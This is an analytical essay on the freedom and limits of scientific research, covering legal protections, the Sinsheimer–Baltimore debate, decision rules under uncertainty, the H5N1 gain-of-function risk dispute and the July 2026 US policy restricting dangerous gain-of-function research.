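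*Novel Reflections on the Autonomy and Responsibility of Science* sets out the view that freedom is the most effective way to organise curiosity-driven research. It also gives the usual reason for outside oversight, that scientists never act from curiosity alone but also respond to funders, employers and rivals.

### What the law protects

Governments that join the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, agree under Article 15 to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research and creative activity". The same article gives everyone a right to benefit from scientific progress. Article 4 allows governments to limit the covenant's rights by law to promote the general welfare, and a narrow law to prevent a pandemic would probably qualify. The United States signed the covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it.

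Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", but the Charter's official explanations derive this freedom mainly from freedom of thought and expression, and make it subject to respect for human dignity. Article 52 permits legal limits that are necessary and proportionate. Article 3 prohibits reproductive cloning, so the drafters didn't think that freedom of research covered all biological research.

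The American constitution does not mention research. Some lawyers argue that the First Amendment, which protects speech, must also protect research, because people would have less to speak about without it. They cite *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), in which the Supreme Court compared academic researchers with reporters. The case is an awkward precedent because the reporters lost and had to answer a grand jury's questions like anyone else. The Court has never decided whether the amendment protects experiments.

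Under American speech law, a city can stop a march from blocking a hospital entrance much more easily than it can ban marches for an unpopular cause. Most rules on research likewise concern how scientists work, such as requirements for volunteers' consent or sealed laboratories for dangerous germs. A rule against learning something because of what people might do with the knowledge is much harder to defend as a safety measure. Research that makes a pathogen more dangerous raises both concerns, since the organism might escape and a terrorist might use the published results.

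Software doesn't fit this division well, because people can both read code and run it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but acknowledged that a government may have good reason to regulate what the code does.

All three systems protect scientists who publish or argue much more firmly than those who run experiments, and none entitles anyone to public money for a particular project. The scientific profession also attaches conditions to this freedom in its own statements. John Sulston, a Nobel laureate in medicine, quotes the International Council for Science on "the free and responsible practice of science" in his foreword to Giordano, Coggon and Cappato's *Scientific Freedom* (2012).

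### Sinsheimer and Baltimore

Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist at the California Institute of Technology, thought the law's usual concern with methods left out something important. In *An Inquiry Into Inquiry* (1976), he found limits on how scientists work easy to justify. They should not experiment on people without consent or expose the public to hazards it never accepted. Recombinant organisms worried him more than fallout or DDT because they reproduce, which could make a leak irreversible.

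His more controversial question was whether people would be better off without certain answers, however safely scientists obtained them. He gave four examples of research that he thought likely to do more harm than good:

- Attempts to contact intelligent beings elsewhere, because the discovery of a superior civilisation might crush human self-respect and science along with it.
- Cheaper ways to separate isotopes, which would make electricity slightly cheaper and bombs far easier to build.
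- A simple method of choosing a child's sex, which could unbalance the population.
- Indiscriminate research on ageing, if its purpose was to abolish ageing and not just to relieve the infirmities of old age.

Scientists usually replied that they only make discoveries, and that society decides how to use them. Sinsheimer called this "very largely a cop-out". He argued that societies adopt almost anything that gives pleasure, makes money or seems to strengthen national defence, and that a state with enough control to prevent this would be an unpleasant place to live and a poor one for science. If nobody can stop a discovery from being used, the remaining option is to stop or delay the discovery itself.

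Two years later, in *The Presumptions of Science*, Sinsheimer (1978) replaced "forbidden knowledge" with "inopportune" knowledge, meaning knowledge that arrives before a society can cope with it. He had already suggested that the power to predict should not get too far ahead of the power to prevent. He doubted, for example, that it was useful to predict the effects of an untreatable genetic defect. But he was unsure of his own remedy, because he thought people with the power to restrain inquiry would probably abuse it, as the Inquisition and Lysenko had.

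David Baltimore, who won a Nobel Prize in 1975, replied to the 1976 article by name in his essay *Limiting science*. The essay came out in the same 1978 collection as Sinsheimer's second piece. Holton and Morison (1979) reissued that collection as a book, *Limits of scientific inquiry*, and Dædalus' *50 years* (2005) reprinted the essay. Baltimore had signed the 1974 call for restraint on recombinant DNA, but by 1978 he thought that people had exaggerated the safety problem. A Senate bill for a national commission alarmed him because the commission's remit extended from safety to ethics. He saw this as an invitation to decide which research to permit.

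Baltimore argued that society neither should nor could choose the directions of basic research. It should not, he thought, because any criterion for closing a subject expresses the ideology of whoever is in power. He recalled that in the 1920s German politicians and scientists embraced racial breeding while the Soviet Union embraced the inheritance of acquired traits, with disastrous results in both countries. He also accused his opponents of an "Error of Futurism", the belief that anyone can predict the future of society from present evidence. For example, longer lives would be a burden if birth rates stayed the same, but birth rates might fall.

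Baltimore argued that "society can choose to have either more science or less science", but cannot choose which science to have. He used X-rays as an example. If someone around 1900 had wanted to see inside patients, the obvious plan would have been to pay medical scientists to shine bright lights through skin, but the answer came from a physicist who discovered a new kind of radiation. The key to ageing might likewise come from work on viruses or plants, so closing the institute for research on ageing would not prevent anyone from finding it.

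Later events support him on some of Sinsheimer's examples. Birth rates did fall, in the United States and across most of the world. The imbalance between the sexes arrived too, and in the mid-2000s Chinese families had about 120 boys for every 100 girls. But it came largely from abortions after ultrasound scans, which doctors had developed to check on pregnancies. Sinsheimer foresaw the harm, but halting research on choosing a child's sex would have done little to prevent it.

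Isotope separation is different. It has a narrow purpose, and cheaper enrichment would clearly make nuclear weapons easier to build, which is why Bostrom picked the same example four decades later. Baltimore's argument hardly applies to it, because he limited his case to basic research and accepted that society could prevent a particular pesticide or weapon with little damage to science. He also accepted that funders already steer research and that a general cut in funds could slow it down.

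Baltimore also set the standard for success too high when he said that only closing down all science could guarantee that nobody made a given discovery. Sinsheimer had asked for "guidance and pacing, not eternal prohibition", and a delay of ten years might be enough for a society to prepare. Baltimore's argument is convincing against closing a subject as broad as ageing, but it is much weaker as a defence of an experiment designed to produce a dangerous result.

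### Is an experiment an action?

Baltimore and Sinsheimer argued mostly about knowledge, while the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas was more interested in how scientists get it. *A ciência pode tudo?* (Oliveira and Souza, 2021) sets out his argument, which he first published in 1976.

Jonas accepted complete freedom to think and to seek the truth. One person's knowledge takes nothing from anyone else, and simply knowing something harms no one. When scholars mainly contemplated the world, they could reasonably claim to be outside ordinary morality, apart from duties such as honesty and careful reasoning. Modern scientists depend on powerful instruments and on funders who expect useful results, and they learn by intervening in the world. Their experiments are therefore actions, and people are responsible for how their actions affect others.

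This matters because experiments are not always small and contained. A chemist who mixes a few grams in a flask puts few people at risk, but Jonas thought that the world itself had become a laboratory, where scientists might learn from a completed experiment that they should never have done it. Recombinant DNA was his most troubling case. A biologist has to make a new organism to find out what it can do, because a simulation is not enough. The organism is alive, can reproduce, and may escape.

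Jonas's argument that experiments are actions defeats the claim that freedom of thought covers laboratory work, but it doesn't show which experiments are wrong, since a harmless experiment like dropping a ball is also an action. It shows only that experimenters have to answer for risks to other people, as builders and drivers do. Whether a particular experiment is wrong has to depend on the size of the risk. The argument also hardly applies to someone who works out a dangerous method on paper, because that person has so far only thought and written.

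Philosophers who agree that science is a form of action disagree about control. *Political philosophy of experimentation* (Simons, 2025) describes a group of philosophers who treat experiments as political for much the same reason as Jonas. One of them, the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois, thought the main question about science was whether people want to live in the world it builds. But he was reluctant to impose limits in advance because he valued technology's openness and unpredictability.

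### Why laws against research often fail

Even if a government has the right to forbid an experiment, a law against it may work badly. Lawyers who distrust such laws point out that scientists can move abroad, legislators write poor definitions, nobody can predict what research will find, laws stay in force after the reasons for them have gone, and politicians have interests of their own.

When American policy was hostile to research on embryonic stem cells, some prominent researchers moved to places that welcomed it. A worldwide agreement would prevent this, but the United Nations failed to produce a binding one even on reproductive cloning. Every government on record opposed reproductive cloning, but they could not agree on whether to prohibit cloning embryos for research as well. Inspectors would also struggle to verify what a private laboratory was doing. How much relocation matters depends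 on the danger of the research. A state that loses a stem-cell researcher to another state has still kept the work off its own territory, which may be all its voters wanted. But if a law leads a virologist to move a dangerous experiment to a country with worse laboratories, it may have increased the risk for everyone.

The problem of defining what to ban is real but can be partly solved. After the birth of Dolly, legislators in at least 26 American states introduced bills against human cloning, with at least 14 different definitions of it. Some bills would have criminalized copying cells or molecules, which is routine in biology, or even having identical twins. In 2004 voters in Mendocino County, California, passed an ordinance on genetically modified organisms that wrongly defined DNA as "a complex protein". Competent advisers could have caught these mistakes. They would have more trouble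 anticipating how a field will change after a law is passed, so a law against a particular outcome, such as the birth of a cloned child, should last longer than one against a technique.

Scientists most often defend dangerous research by arguing that no one can predict what it will lead to. In 1889 two researchers in Germany who were studying digestion removed a dog's pancreas and found that the dog developed diabetes, which eventually led others to insulin. Research that looks dangerous may also produce the vaccine against the danger. But this reasoning would protect any experiment, since every experiment might turn up something good. The philosopher Heather Douglas gave a better answer in a 2022 article in New Humanist, which is that useful discoveries can often be made in more than one way. Doctors developed one of the first chemotherapy drugs from research on mustard gas, yet nobody supposes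 that medicine would have no chemotherapy if armies had never used chemical weapons.

Old laws can be hard to repeal. In 1958 Congress prohibited food additives that caused cancer in animals, whatever the dose. Scientists later found that perhaps half of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses, but Congress didn't relax the rule until 1996, and then only for pesticide residues. An expiry date would reduce this problem by forcing legislators to review the law. But when a hazard is irreversible, the law should be somewhat hard to repeal, because it protects people poorly if one enthusiastic government can quickly remove it.

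Politicians' interests can make a legislature behave badly. Almost everyone supported a ban on reproductive cloning, but members of Congress held it up because they wanted to ban research cloning with it. But scientists have interests too, including careers, grants and shares in companies. If having an interest disqualified legislators from deciding, it would also disqualify most researchers.

These problems are good reasons to reserve criminal law for severe dangers and to draw it narrowly. People who distrust criminal law often prefer codes of conduct and pressure from colleagues, which are easier to revise and can apply across borders. But informal pressure has drawbacks too. Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011), in *Forbidden Knowledge*, interviewed 41 academic researchers and concluded that much of what scientists treat as off limits comes from their everyday practices, not from formal rules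 alone. A general feeling among colleagues that a subject is trouble is much harder to challenge than a statute, which a researcher can contest in court.

### Conditions for a legitimate restriction

Douglas accepts that some restrictions on research are justified, but she told New Humanist that they must be explicit, known to everyone, precise in what they cover, and open to debate about whether they are still needed. One of her favourite examples is the French Académie des Sciences, which announced in the 1770s that it would no longer consider papers on perpetual motion machines. Everyone knew the rule, its scope was clear, and inventors were free to keep trying at their own expense.

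Her example of a bad restriction is the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, from using its injury prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". The agency treated this ban on funding advocacy as covering research on gun violence in general, and Congress did not clarify the matter until 2018. Officials who feared for their budget had good reason to read the amendment broadly. A vague rule on dangerous biology could have the same effect, and the safety research that the rule's sponsors wanted might be the first to stop.

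Meeting these conditions doesn't make a restriction wise, since a legislature could forbid something harmless in clear language. Douglas leaves that judgement to politics. She thinks scientists who object should argue that the knowledge matters more than the moral concern, or that their work doesn't conflict with it, instead of complaining that the restriction infringes their freedom.

### Doing the experiment and publishing it

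Even precise rules work only if someone knows what to forbid. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that, while trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for wild mice, a serious farm pest, they had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that could overcome vaccination against mousepox. The virus does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and critics feared that someone might apply the finding to a human virus.

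*Self-censorship*, a discussion of scientists who experiment on themselves, separates the "performance question", whether it is ethical to do an experiment, from the "publication question", whether it is ethical to publish the findings as research. People may be free to take risks with their own bodies even if a journal has good reason to refuse the paper. The mousepox case shows that the two questions can also have different answers when the danger is to others. A committee that reviewed the plan beforehand would have seen a pest-control project and had little reason to object, and the serious question arose only when the scientists had their result.

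By publishing, the scientists warned governments and vaccine researchers that such a virus was possible, and allowed others to check the work. They also showed anyone with hostile intentions that the approach was worth trying. They could instead have reported the danger without the details that would help somebody reproduce the work. In a 2007 draft report, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, said researchers could explain the context, remove sensitive material, delay the paper, limit it to qualified readers or, in rare cases, publish nothing. Scientists argued over much the same choices in the later dispute about H5N1 influenza.

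The law makes research especially difficult to control at the publication stage. A funding agency can, with little legal trouble, refuse to pay for an experiment, but a government that tried to suppress a finished paper would be restricting speech. In 1985 President Reagan issued a directive that made it American policy to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Editors and authors can voluntarily hold back details, but a rival who makes the same discovery may publish them. Officials therefore have the most power before an experiment begins, when they may not know that it is dangerous, as with mousepox.

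## How can risks and benefits be weighed when neither is known?

Officials usually have to permit or refuse an experiment before anyone knows what it will produce. They cannot look up the chance that it will start an epidemic or lead to a vaccine. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have proposed rules for such decisions, but the rules are hard to apply to gain-of-function research on pathogens. Two published estimates of the chance that a single laboratory will set off a pandemic start from the same accident records but differ by a factor of about 40 million.

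### Three decision rules

The standard rule in economics is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and will otherwise lead to a treatment that saves 500. The expected loss is 100 lives and the expected gain is almost 500, so by this rule the experiment should go ahead. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss rises to 1,000 lives and the experiment should not go ahead.

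Applying the rule requires probabilities, but for an event that has never happened these are largely guesses. In the example, a tenfold error in one guess reverses the answer, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. The rule also counts all deaths equally, whether or not the victims stood to gain from the experiment or had even heard of it.

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require restraint before anyone has proved a serious harm. Governments adopted a weak form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Few people object to this form, mainly because it leaves so much undecided. A government that ordered a few inspections and one that closed every laboratory could both claim to be following it.

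The strong form of the precautionary principle requires restraint whenever an activity threatens serious harm, unless the people who want to go ahead can show that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong precaution forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each might do serious harm. A regulator who holds back a new drug leaves patients with the disease, and a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein thought the principle seemed to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

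Defenders of the rule can answer that the burden should fall on whoever creates a new danger, not on someone who leaves an old one in place. This resolves the contradiction, but it means giving less weight to deaths in a natural epidemic than to deaths in an artificial one, and it is hard to see why a health ministry should make that distinction.

Under another rule from decision theory, called maximin, people ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This has some appeal when nobody knows the odds, but it is absurd as a general rule. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi gave the example of a New Yorker with a tedious, badly paid job who receives a much better offer in Chicago. Accepting it means taking a plane, which might crash, so under maximin the New Yorker should keep the bad job.

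The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered objections of this sort in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting when worst-case reasoning applies. He adapted his conditions from John Rawls:

- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that they cannot accept.
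- The outcomes they fear are realistic and not merely imaginable.

The New Yorker's choice does not meet at least two of these conditions, since airlines' crash rates are well known and a better job matters a good deal. Most everyday choices fail to meet at least one, so Gardiner's version of precaution does not forbid everything. But someone must still judge which threats are realistic and which gains matter little, and people who disagree about a technology will probably disagree about those judgements too.

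### The H5N1 dispute

H5N1 is a bird influenza virus. By 2011 it was known to have infected only a few hundred people, more than half of whom had died, but it did not pass readily from person to person. That year two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, produced forms of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for people. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the researchers wanted to find genetic markers that would help health officials spot dangerous strains in nature.

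According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity first advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that a malicious reader could use. In March 2012 it reversed its advice on the revised papers, unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other, and both appeared in full. Meanwhile, the researchers and their colleagues had agreed to a 60-day moratorium, which they eventually extended to a year.

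Two years later the best-known American government laboratories had a run of accidents. They shipped live anthrax that they believed was dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild influenza strain with H5N1. None of the accidents involved gain-of-function work, but they undermined the claim that good laboratories don't make such mistakes. In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air. It also asked researchers with existing grants or other sources of money to stop voluntarily.

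The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services began reviewing the most dangerous proposals at a level above the funding agency. Researchers could get money to create a pathogen only if it was a credible source of a future human pandemic. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important of the criteria. Learning how to fight a pathogen that would never arise without the experiment protects people only from a danger the experiment created.

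In the seven years after 2017, only four proposals went through this review. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 respondents said their institutions did work that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or the review was missing most of the work it was meant to cover, and Epstein finds neither explanation very reassuring.

### One calculation, two answers

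The pause was meant to give experts time to measure the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, showed how this might work for influenza. They multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection in a year by the chance that it spreads around the world and by the number of people who would then die.

They estimated the chance of infection from American records of laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. Laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had 4 infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent a year for each laboratory. The estimated chance of spread was 5 to 60 percent, a range from several simple models. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory doing this work a chance of about 0.01 to 0.1 percent a year of starting a pandemic, or roughly one pandemic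 every 1,000 to 10,000 years. Ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 1 to 10 percent chance of starting one.

Past influenza pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would kill between 1 percent of the people it infected, if it had become much milder, and 60 percent, if it stayed as lethal as H5N1 appeared to be. For a population of about 7 billion, those inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. (The paper has 2 million and 1.4 billion; the lower number looks like a slip, since the final result agrees with 17 million.) Multiplying these by the chance of a pandemic gives an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work. A second set of records, from the government's infectious disease laboratories, gave higher figures.

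Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons why it might be too high or too low. It might be too high because many of the laboratories have better equipment than level 3 requires, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. But the records included infections only at level 3 and laboratory-years at other levels too, which makes the infection rate look lower than it is.

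In January 2015 Fouchier recalculated the risk of infection for his own laboratory in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he started with a rate below 1 in 70,000 per worker per year. He divided this by 10 for his laboratory's airtight cabinets, training and other precautions, then reduced it by 65 percent for vaccination and by a further 80 percent for prompt treatment with antiviral drugs. The result was below 1 in 10 million, or less than one infection in a million years for ten workers.

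Fouchier then lowered his estimate of the chance that an infection would spread, starting from the same 5 to 60 percent. He divided it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker should give off less virus, and by 100 again because a worker in quarantine would meet at most one person instead of about a hundred. He then halved it because the virus had adapted to ferrets, not people. He calculated that an infection would occur and spread less than once in 33 billion years, and compared this with the Earth's age of about 5 billion years.

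| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory each year | 0.2 percent | Below 0.0001 percent | 2,000 |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5 to 60 percent | 0.00025 to 0.003 percent | 20,000 |
| Outbreaks per laboratory | One in 1,000 to 10,000 years | Less than one in 33 billion years | About 40 million |

The chance of spread accounts for more of the gap than the chance of infection does. If Fouchier had kept his own infection rate but left the chance of spread at 60 percent, his answer would have fallen from 33 billion years to about 1.7 million. Almost all of the reduction in the chance of spread comes from the two divisions by 100.

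In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) objected that Fouchier had no data to support dividing the risk by 100 for quarantine, and that his factor of 10 for better equipment was arbitrary. They estimated from clinical studies that vaccination and drugs would make a worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, and only if the infection was noticed in time. They also thought he had counted some safeguards twice, since many of the workers in the original records were already vaccinated or had been treated promptly. The absence of viral infections in his records is also weak evidence of safety. By a common statistical rule, no cases in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15 percent, which is close to the figure he was trying to replace.

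A more basic problem is that Fouchier multiplied his safeguards as though each would fail independently. Treatment and quarantine both depend on someone knowing that an accident has happened, so both fail if an infection goes unnoticed. If one infection in a hundred went unnoticed and then spread as easily as Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed, that alone would make the chance of spread 200 times higher than Fouchier's figure. In three recent incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff carried dangerous material out of the high-containment laboratory because they thought it was harmless, so airtight cabinets could not have protected the people who received it.

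Fouchier's estimate of once in 33 billion years is so low that the chance of an error in his reasoning matters more than the estimate itself. Lipsitch and Inglesby took this point from earlier work by the philosopher Toby Ord and colleagues. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that Fouchier is wrong and the true risk is 0.01 percent a year, that possibility alone adds about three times as much risk as his entire estimate. No argument about human behaviour in laboratories is reliable enough to support a figure that low.

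Fouchier was right that a figure for the average laboratory probably overstates the risk in his own, which Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted in principle, and that unrecorded mild cases of H5N1 would put its fatality rate below 60 percent. He also reported that ten years of influenza transmission studies had produced no recorded infections among laboratory staff. The lower end of the original estimate is harder to dismiss than the upper end, 1.4 million expected deaths a year, which requires pessimistic values at every step.

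### Are the benefits real?

Supporters of the H5N1 experiments claimed that the work had proved the virus could gain the ability to spread between mammals after only a few genetic changes. Officials could then look for the same changes in viruses from birds and patients and decide which strains to make vaccines against. Virologists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that they had sent teams to Cambodia because viruses there carried some of these changes.

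Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted that this had improved anyone's decisions. The same genetic change can have different effects in different strains, and nobody had ever identified a pandemic influenza virus before it caused a pandemic. The strain that caused the 2009 pandemic, which killed at least 100,000 people, lacked one of the best-known warning markers, so an official who trusted that marker might have paid attention to some other virus. Several governments were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccines before the experiments proved that the virus could change, and Lipsitch and Inglesby could see no effect of that proof on preparations afterwards.

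They also pointed out that Fouchier's safety argument weakened the case for his experiments. He had argued that his viruses were probably less dangerous to people because they had adapted to ferrets, but the experiments are useful for surveillance only if results in ferrets apply to people. If a quarter of the viruses made this way were dangerous to humans, the risk would be a quarter of the original estimate, which is still very high, and officials who relied on the markers would pursue the wrong strain three times out of four.

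Later evidence suggests that ferrets are a useful but imperfect guide to how influenza spreads in humans. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (2015) compared how often each subtype of influenza spread in the two species, and found that the ferret results explained 66 percent of the variation in human transmission. The samples were too small to classify any particular virus with confidence. The correlation makes the surveillance argument more plausible than Lipsitch and Inglesby allowed, but it weakens Fouchier's reassurance that a virus adapted to ferrets would be unlikely to spread among people.

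Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that money taken from these dangerous experiments would pay for other research, which could also have unexpected results. This is a good reply to a virologist who argues that the most valuable results will be the ones nobody expects. The fair comparison is between a research programme that includes the dangerous experiments and one that spends the same money on safer studies, better surveillance and vaccines. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, drew a similar test from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on people that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. Under their test, an experiment that endangers life must offer benefits that outweigh the danger and that no safer method could provide.

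*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the dispute, notes that the code was written with the subjects of experiments in mind, and that Lipsitch and his co-authors knowingly extended it to everyone whom an escaped virus might infect. The extension seems right, since a volunteer can at least refuse. The same analysis describes their conclusion as a presumption that creating these pathogens is unjustified unless an objective, quantitative study shows otherwise. Strong precaution sets the same burden of proof, although they argued for it by comparing risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, a rival group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied in 2014 that this comparison is hard to make accurately because the results of such research are often unexpected.

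### What the rules recommend

On Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, a laboratory would have to save over 2,000 more lives per year of work than safer research would for its expected benefit to exceed its expected harm. On Fouchier's figure, the risk of a pandemic that killed 1.6 billion people would add only about 0.05 expected deaths a year, so almost any benefit would justify the work. Averaging the estimates does not help Fouchier's side much, because someone who gives 99 percent weight to his figure and 1 percent to his critics' lowest estimate should still expect about 20 deaths a year from each laboratory.

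Strong precaution is open to Sunstein's objection that it rules out both doing the research and stopping it. Laboratories can't prove that a virus will never escape, nor can critics prove that stopping the work won't leave the world less prepared for a natural pandemic, which influenza has caused about once every 30 years. Weak precaution avoids this problem and supports something like the 2014 pause, which covered three kinds of virus, allowed exceptions for urgent work, and was supposed to end once the government had a better procedure.

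Gardiner's version seems to fit the case partly. A disagreement by a factor of 40 million is good evidence that nobody has reliable probabilities, a pandemic is an unacceptable outcome, and accidents in good laboratories are realistic. But a natural pandemic is just as bad, so if the research could prevent one, refusing it also has an unacceptable worst outcome. Worst-case reasoning therefore favours stopping the experiments only if they add little to what safer work can offer.

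The rules differ less in practice than in theory, because applying any of them requires judging the benefits. There is little evidence that experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily provide benefits that safer methods could not. This is a good reason for a government to refuse most of these experiments, but it doesn't justify a rule so broad that it also stops the safer work.

### The American policy of July 2026

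Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed in May 2025, suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work and called for a new policy. Suspicion that the COVID-19 virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan had made the subject political, though Epstein wrote that there was still no definitive evidence either way. Experts soon complained that the order was vague and too broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while Lipsitch gave it cautious support. By July, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) was protesting on behalf of 40 organisations that agencies had suspended dozens of grants, some for work long regarded as essential to public health.

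The policy itself is dated 20 July 2026. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, welcomed it as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. At the hearing to confirm him as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), he had promised the public strong oversight of the research it supports. Under the text that ASPR published, research with a biological agent falls into this category if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

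- making the agent more harmful, which a footnote extends to creating mirror organisms;
- disrupting immunity to the agent, or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
- making it resistant to drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
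- creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". These include substantial damage to public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples are a surge of patients large enough to stop the health system from working properly and a loss of trade in an important farm product.

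This second condition largely determines which research is covered, because the seven outcomes include a great deal of ordinary microbiology. Scientists often change an organism's properties without endangering anyone. But the condition requires only that the research "could" have such consequences, with no minimum probability, and a cautious official can imagine ways that many experiments might lead to widespread illness. The 2017 rules were narrower, applying only when the resulting pathogen was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people.

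Federal agencies may not fund research that meets both conditions, or life sciences research in countries that the government lists as a concern. The rules prohibit funding but do not ban the research itself. Even so, institutions that break them can lose their existing grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Institutions must also certify their compliance as a condition of payment, so a false certificate could lead to a fraud case.

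A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes but can still receive money after review. Whether a project is prohibited therefore depends on whether its risk is "substantial" or just more than trivial, and the drafters did not define "substantial". Their treatment of benefits is not much clearer. They start by stating that in some clear cases the benefits do not outweigh the risks, but then prohibit a whole category because of what could happen. A footnote adds that officials should weigh the contribution some research makes to medical countermeasures. If that applies to prohibited work, the prohibition has an exception of unknown size.

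Funding agencies must set up a single review body for the whole government, with experts in subjects ranging from microbiology to law enforcement and ethics. The body normally has 90 days to examine a proposal, and it may recommend funding only if the researchers have changed their plan to exclude any dangerous work. Its members can't have conflicts of interest. But the body isn't fully independent, because some members will be officials, and the agencies that want to fund research both create it and make the final decision.

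The body also sees mainly what scientists choose to send it. Each lead researcher first decides whether a project belongs in either category, and a committee at the researcher's own institution then does the first assessment. The 2017 system, which produced four reviews in seven years, seems to have failed at roughly this stage. The new body may audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers have declared harmless, and those audits could matter more than the reviews.

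Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. A scientist may use software to design a new biological agent, and the policy applies only when a proposal includes plans to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House would instead convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. The exemption makes sense as a rule about accidents, because a computer file cannot infect a laboratory worker. But it does not address misuse, since someone could easily copy a completed design and make the agent elsewhere without federal funding.

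### Too loose and too strict

ASM (2026) supported strong oversight but objected to the policy's broad definitions, high penalties, and ambiguous line between dangerous and potentially dangerous work. It expected the policy to weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should fund safer facilities and training instead. Better facilities would reduce accidents, but they would not stop anyone from misusing published results.

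Lipsitch, who had campaigned for stricter controls for more than a decade, was not satisfied either. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes him as saying that the ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage all research related to infectious disease.

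The same wording can allow too much research or block too much. An agency that reads "substantial risk" narrowly could approve nearly everything by treating the risks as merely potential. An agency that reads "could result" broadly could stop studies of how drug resistance develops, and a university facing five years without federal money might abandon the work without being told to. The drafters say that they are not prohibiting "essential" medical products and countermeasures, but researchers can rarely prove early on that a project will lead to one.

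Guidance from the agencies could settle much of this. One section of the policy requires it within 120 days (by 17 November 2026), and another within 180 days (by 16 January 2027). NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the earlier deadline and keeps projects flagged under the executive order paused until the agency has set its own requirements. As of early December, NIH does not appear to have published those requirements. If it has not, some researchers have been waiting since 2025 to learn whether their work is classed as dangerous, potentially dangerous or neither.

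A funding agency's guidance cannot close the gap for privately funded research. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that critics of the previous policy, from 2024, had already asked Congress to extend it to all such research, whoever paid for it. That would take further legislation, according to a footnote in the new policy. For now, universities that accept federal life sciences funds must report privately funded gain-of-function work once a year, though the policy only encourages them to stop it. A company that takes no federal money doesn't have to report anything under the policy. It must still obey the separate laws on handling listed pathogens, but otherwise the government can only urge it to adopt similar safeguards and warn that refusing may count against it if it applies for a grant.

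## Can scientists restrain their own field?

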